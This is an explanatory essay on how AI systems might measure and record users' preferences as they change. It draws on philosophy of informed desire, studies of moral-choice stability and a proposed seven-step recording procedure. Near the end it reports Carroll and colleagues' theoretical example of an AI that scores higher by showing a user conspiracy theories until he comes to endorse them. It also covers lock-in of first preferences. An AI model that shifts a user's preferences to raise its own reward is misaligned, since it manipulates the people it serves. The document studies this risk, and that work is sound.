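Other philosophers doubt that full information leads to a single answer. David Velleman argues in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that people can represent the same facts in different ways, with different effects on what they want. A smoker can read a death rate, study a diagram of a lung or picture her uncle coughing. All three may be accurate, and Brandt requires her to think about the facts vividly but doesn't specify which representation to use.

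In an earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the informed person would need to know what very different lives are like from the inside. But experiencing one life can change how the next one feels. A year in a monastery, for example, would be different for someone who had just spent a year running a nightclub. And someone who has tried every alternative can't easily know what it is like to live contentedly without having heard of them. Sobel considers letting the person forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but he doubts that she could then compare the lives fairly.

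Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that information also changes the person who receives it. A person's character affects how she responds to each fact, and the facts she learns first can change her character and so her response to later ones. Learning the same facts in different orders could therefore produce different informed versions of her, who want different things for her. A version of her able to take in every fact might also be so unlike her that she would have little reason to follow its advice.

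These arguments concern an imaginary person who knows everything, but Hauser's study of car and phone choices suggests that order matters in ordinary reflection too.

A defender of Brandt or Railton can reply that the order often makes no difference. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body, and no accurate presentation of the medical facts is likely to make milk the better choice. Where fair presentations lead to different answers, the defender can accept that the person has no single informed preference. This seems right for the parent who could reasonably choose any of the three nurseries.

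That reply depends on the presentations being fair. Several chatbots could lead people to the same answer simply because they share a slant, as may have happened with the three in Rahman's experiment.

### Whether the person would endorse it

Railton thought that what is good for someone must be able to appeal to her, at least if she were rational and aware of the facts. Otherwise we would have "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati goes further and argues that the person must also support the conditions for deciding what is good for her. Roughly, when she thinks sensibly about her life in ordinary circumstances, she must care about what she would want under those conditions. For example, a user might accept the conclusions she reaches after a good night's sleep and a talk with her sister, but not those she reaches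 after an hour with a salesman.

John Christman applies a similar idea to the past in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Successful indoctrination teaches people to approve of their indoctrination, so Christman adds that nothing must have interfered with the person's ability to reflect on the process. This condition helps with extreme cases such as hypnosis, but it is harder to say whether ten minutes with a flattering chatbot interferes with that ability.

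### Tests a system could use

Christman's account suggests a practical test. A system could show the user her earlier answer, her new one and what happened in between, and ask which answer she stands by. She needs to see both because people often don't notice that their opinions have changed.

In Strandberg's experiments, people who corrected an altered answer mostly kept their original view. A week later, only 10 per cent of the corrected answers in the first experiment and 8 per cent in the second had crossed the midpoint. But people had been more confident in those answers from the start. A better test would reveal the alteration to a random half of the people who had missed it and then ask all of them again.

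The explanation needs to be specific, because a general warning gives a user little to check. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Most didn't notice its influence on their attitudes, and warnings did not reduce it. It would be more useful to tell a user that six minutes of the conversation were about her salary and one was about her partner, or that a figure she found convincing was wrong. If she still prefers the new answer, she may have good reasons, or the explanation may have been too weak to undo the influence. Asking her again a few days later would help show which.

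The second test is whether another order of prompts leads to the same answer. A user can't repeat the conversation afresh, but software can randomise the order across users. Suppose 60 per cent of those who discuss salary first want to accept a job, compared with 40 per cent of those who discuss their partner first. If the groups are large and otherwise alike, at least 20 in every 100 users would have given a different answer with the other order. Kahneman's question about the lost theatre ticket passes this test. But both orders can leave out the same important consideration, so the choice of topics should vary too.

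The third test is to argue the opposite case. If an assistant's questions have led a user to prefer a quiet street, the assistant could make the best case for a short commute. If she goes straight back to her old view, her answer may depend mainly on what she heard last. If she doesn't, the new view may be well founded, or she may just have become better at defending it, like the participants in Bernard and colleagues' experiments. The result would be more convincing if users who heard the two cases in reverse order reached the same view.

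A system should apply these tests to the original answer too. The user may have wanted a short commute because of an advertisement she saw years ago, or because her father always complained about the train. If she rejects the new answer after learning how it came about, she might reject the old one for the same reason.

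## What to record, and when to ask again

To judge whether reflection has changed someone's preference, a system needs a measure of how much their answers change without guidance. Two studies by overlapping teams measured this by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. The results suggest a procedure for deciding what to store, although nobody appears to have tested the full procedure.

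### How much answers move by themselves

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with their details reordered to make them harder to recognise.

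On pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, participants repeated their own answers about 99 per cent of the time. On pairs that divided people, Boerstler and colleagues say that participants changed around 10 to 18 per cent of their answers, though the averages for the four individual pairs range only from 10 to 14 per cent. The samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

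In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. When people saw the same pairs of patients again, they changed 6 to 20 per cent of their answers, and they changed more when both patients had several points in their favour.

These percentages count departures from a person's usual answer, so they understate how often two answers will disagree. Someone who picks Patient A in eight sessions out of ten counts as 20 per cent unstable, but two of her ten answers drawn at random will differ 36 per cent of the time. An assistant that asks a question twice is comparing two answers in this way.

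Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the larger of Boerstler's two studies, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). Answers were least stable when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims. Some participants may have been indifferent, in which case choosing differently on another day doesn't mean they changed their minds. Such indifference would be harmless if an assistant were choosing between two similar flats, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the kidney patients would not be indifferent to which of them was chosen.

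### A changed answer or a changed rule

Suppose a participant gives equal weight to how long a patient has waited and how many children the patient has. If two patients are nearly tied, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday while following the same rule. Suppose another participant stops considering children but still picks the same patient, because the patient with more children has also waited longer. Asking her the same question again will not reveal that her rule has changed.

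To look for changes of this kind, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each session's choices and checked how often models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient. In Boerstler's studies, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74 per cent. People therefore seem only slightly more like their earlier selves than like strangers. But 60 choices are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, the models agreed only 88 per cent of the time. The fair comparison is between 80 and 88 per cent, and a real person's rule may be harder to model than the simulated one.

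Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the midpoint on both measures. Both answers and models were relatively stable for 147 people and relatively unstable for 153. Another 49 mostly kept their answers while their models shifted, and 55 did the reverse. AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single AI model trained on everyone's choices, but that model was less accurate for every group. In three of four tests, the personal AI models for the most unstable people also became less accurate as the number of questions since training increased.

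Even people with stable answers came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired and taking a short cut, or have worked out what they cared about. An AI should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues therefore ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither, and say that the answer depends on why the preference changed. Following neither could be right for someone who has not yet formed a view, since she needs more time with the question before anyone acts on her answer.

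### Seven steps, and what supports them

This table sets out the procedure, with a warning sign for each step.

| Step | Sign of failure | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask before any reflection | A second unprompted answer is very different | Tested: a first measurement reveals changes that people don't report |
| 2. Choose a prompt that suits the preference | Similar users reach different answers after different prompts | Researchers have tested the prompts; matching them to preferences is mostly inferred |
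| 3. Ask again at once | The user repeats her first answer without thinking | Tested as a way to measure the immediate shift |
| 4. Ask again after days or weeks, without the prompt | The user remembers her earlier number and repeats it | Tested for group discussion, but apparently not for neutral chatbots |
| 5. Compare the movement with ordinary variation | Many users who never reflected seem to have changed | Ordinary variation tested for moral choices; the cut-off for one user is inferred |
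| 6. Show the user both answers | She endorses whichever answer appears first | Partly tested |
| 7. Store both answers with the date, prompt and confidence, and set a review date | The assistant's predictions get worse before the review | Inferred |

Suppose an assistant asks a user to split 100 points between career and family before it says anything else about the subject, and she gives 60 to career. It would be better to ask twice, a few days apart, before the reflection starts. If she normally gives career about 70 and said 60 after a bad day at work, a later answer of 72 would look like an effect of reflection when she had only returned to normal. Two early answers also give a rough idea of how much her answers vary without reflection.

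A good prompt for this question would be a choice she could really face, such as whether to accept a promotion that takes up two evenings a week. Asking why she values her family is riskier, because she may never have had to defend that value.

Immediately afterwards, the assistant asks for the 100-point split again in the same words. This answer is a poor guide to her settled view, because the chatbot effect that Rahman and colleagues found had almost disappeared by the next task.

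How long the assistant should wait before asking again depends on how long it will use the answer. The students' job ratings drifted back within a week, but a profile that will guide suggestions for a year needs a later check too. When the assistant asks again, it should not mention the promotion or show her the earlier numbers. She may still remember them, so it could also ask her to choose between two imaginary jobs, if the first round included the same kind of choice. Otherwise, she might answer differently only because the question is different.

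Each question should have its own allowance for ordinary variation. In the kidney studies, a single allowance for all pairs would have been far too large for the clear cases and too small for the close ones.

### What to do with the 72

Suppose the user's unprompted answers on different days typically differ by 5 points. After reflecting, she gives career 72 points. Here are three possible results a month later.

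| Before | Right after | A month later | Remaining change | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72 | 62 | 2 points | 17% |
| 60 | 72 | 71 | 11 points | 92% |
| 60 | 72 | 66 | 6 points | 50% |

If she says 62, the shift has faded, because 2 points is well within her ordinary variation. The assistant should go on treating her preference as roughly 60 and keep the 72 only as a record of what she said after discussing the promotion. But if the conversation taught her something true, such as that the promotion involves no weekend work, she may have forgotten it. The assistant can remind her of that fact alone and ask again.

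If she says 71, the change has lasted and is more than twice her ordinary variation. If we treat the 5 points as the standard deviation of a bell curve, a difference of 11 or more would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. That is fairly reassuring for one important preference, but a system tracking 30 preferences for each user would produce nearly one false alarm per user.

The assistant should then ask whether she endorses the new answer. The designers should check whether users who discuss family before career show a similar rise. If those users don't, the assistant should treat her answer of 71 as provisional, even though it lasted.

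An answer of 66 is inconclusive, because it is only just outside her ordinary variation and half the shift has gone. It makes sense to ask her once more later, and until then to check with her before acting on anything that depends on the difference.

### Showing her the record

*PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023, in their own words, how they wanted an AI to behave. About 22 months after they wrote these descriptions, the researchers showed them what they had written and invited them to edit anything out of date. Of 530 people, 488 (92 per cent) agreed that the old answer still represented their preferences.

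This suggests that broad descriptions may not need frequent review. But people saw the old answer before saying what they currently thought, and agreeing with it took less effort than rewriting it. An assistant should therefore ask for a fresh answer before showing the user her earlier ones. It could also vary which answer appears first, to see whether the order affects which one people endorse.

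An entry in the record might then read: "Career 71, family 29; 4 April, with no prompt that day, a month after a conversation about a promotion; fairly sure; ask again in October or if she changes jobs." The earlier entries for 60 and 72 stay beside it. Without the note about the prompt, a later reader couldn't tell that the 72 was a prompted answer.

A number also leaves out what she means by "family". Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a more detailed format with 500 Americans. GPT-4 interviewed them about what a chatbot should consider when answering difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. If someone replied with a slogan, GPT-4 could ask about a time when they had lived by the value behind it, and what they had paid attention to. It then wrote a "values card" listing those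 things, which the person could edit.

The cards separate different meanings of the same word. For example, one card about honesty covers matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and another covers choosing words that the listener won't misunderstand. The process also links values to the situations where they apply. This would help a personal assistant, because someone may put family first when choosing a city and career first when planning a particular week.

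The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, and 89.1 per cent of participants felt that it represented them well. They gave that answer at the end of the session, so it doesn't show whether they would have recognised their cards a month later. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but the interview may have either uncovered that idea or supplied it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a risk of model bias at a later stage, where GPT-4 wrote stories about people moving from one value to a supposedly wiser one. The same concern applies to a card that a model drafts and a person only approves. The cards also don't record how much of one thing the person would give up for another, so an assistant would still need something like the 100-point question.

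### When acting on the record changes the person

An assistant that treats a user's score of 71 for career as a sign that she favours it may send her job advertisements and fill her evenings with courses. By October she may score career at 75, partly because of those advertisements and courses.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. A reward function gives each of the AI's actions a score according to what a person wants. In their model, the AI's actions can change the function itself. They compare several ways of adding up the scores, including these two:

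score by current preferences = sum of the scores for all rounds, each judged by what the person wants in that round

score by initial preferences = sum of the scores for all rounds, each judged by what the person wanted at the start

In one of their examples, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob initially scores being shown them at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores it at +100. If each round is judged by his preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories for three rounds earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does better by converting him.

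An AI that always followed Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone. But if Bob had started out as a believer, it would keep him one, and even draw him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Always following people's first answer can therefore stop them from changing, but an AI that always follows their latest answer can be rewarded for changing them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person that could come about would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing as the only option.

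The cautious rule is more useful when a user's answers are still in doubt. A woman would probably welcome a better-paid job with the same hours whether she gives career 60 points or 72, so the assistant can suggest one freely. It should ask before suggesting a job that would take up her weekends.

Review dates alone don't prevent lock-in. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom the system has already influenced may simply confirm her new preference, which is a reason to keep the original 60 in the record. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how someone's preferences develop with the AI and how they would have developed without it. Nobody can observe both for one user, but designers could compare users whose assistants act on a new answer with users whose assistants wait. All of this is still theory. The examples are deliberately simple and involve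 no human data, so they show that these problems can happen but not how often.

### What the procedure costs

The most obvious drawback of asking again is that it takes the user's time. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani's study, only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions, although the researchers paid them 12 dollars an hour. Those sessions averaged 22 minutes, whereas a 100-point question takes a few seconds, but an assistant that asked about everything three times would still soon be a nuisance. The people who put up with it might also be more consistent than those who gave up, which would make ordinary variation look smaller than it is.

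Boerstler and colleagues suggest that asking once may be enough when a preference is very clear or when a mistake matters little, as with a choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit. Repeated questions are worthwhile when the choice is both close and important. An assistant could therefore ask once about playlists and keep the full procedure for decisions such as moving house.

The record also creates a privacy risk. A dated series of answers about career and family is in effect a diary of someone's doubts about her job or marriage, which her employer or partner might want to read. Full transcripts reveal even more. In *AI and My Values*, the software built a persona from each participant's casual chats, and this persona inferred concrete details that the person had never stated. Storing only the answers and a short description of each prompt would reduce the risk, but it would also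 make it harder to find out later that an assistant had spent, say, six minutes on salary and one on family. One compromise is to keep the transcript until the later check and then delete it, if the user agrees.

The last drawback is that the procedure may treat a real change of mind as noise. Suppose the user's father falls ill and she lowers her rating for career from 60 to 40. An assistant that averages the two answers will act on 50, a number she never gave, and one that waits a month for confirmation will keep suggesting jobs in other cities while she is trying to be near him. The waiting period should therefore apply only to changes that follow the assistant's prompts. When the user announces a change herself, the assistant should normally act on it at once and note the reason if she offers one.

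Even that rule has hard cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She may have changed her mind, or this may be the kind of temptation she wanted help resisting. A dated record would at least let the assistant show her, before she decides, what she asked for and when.
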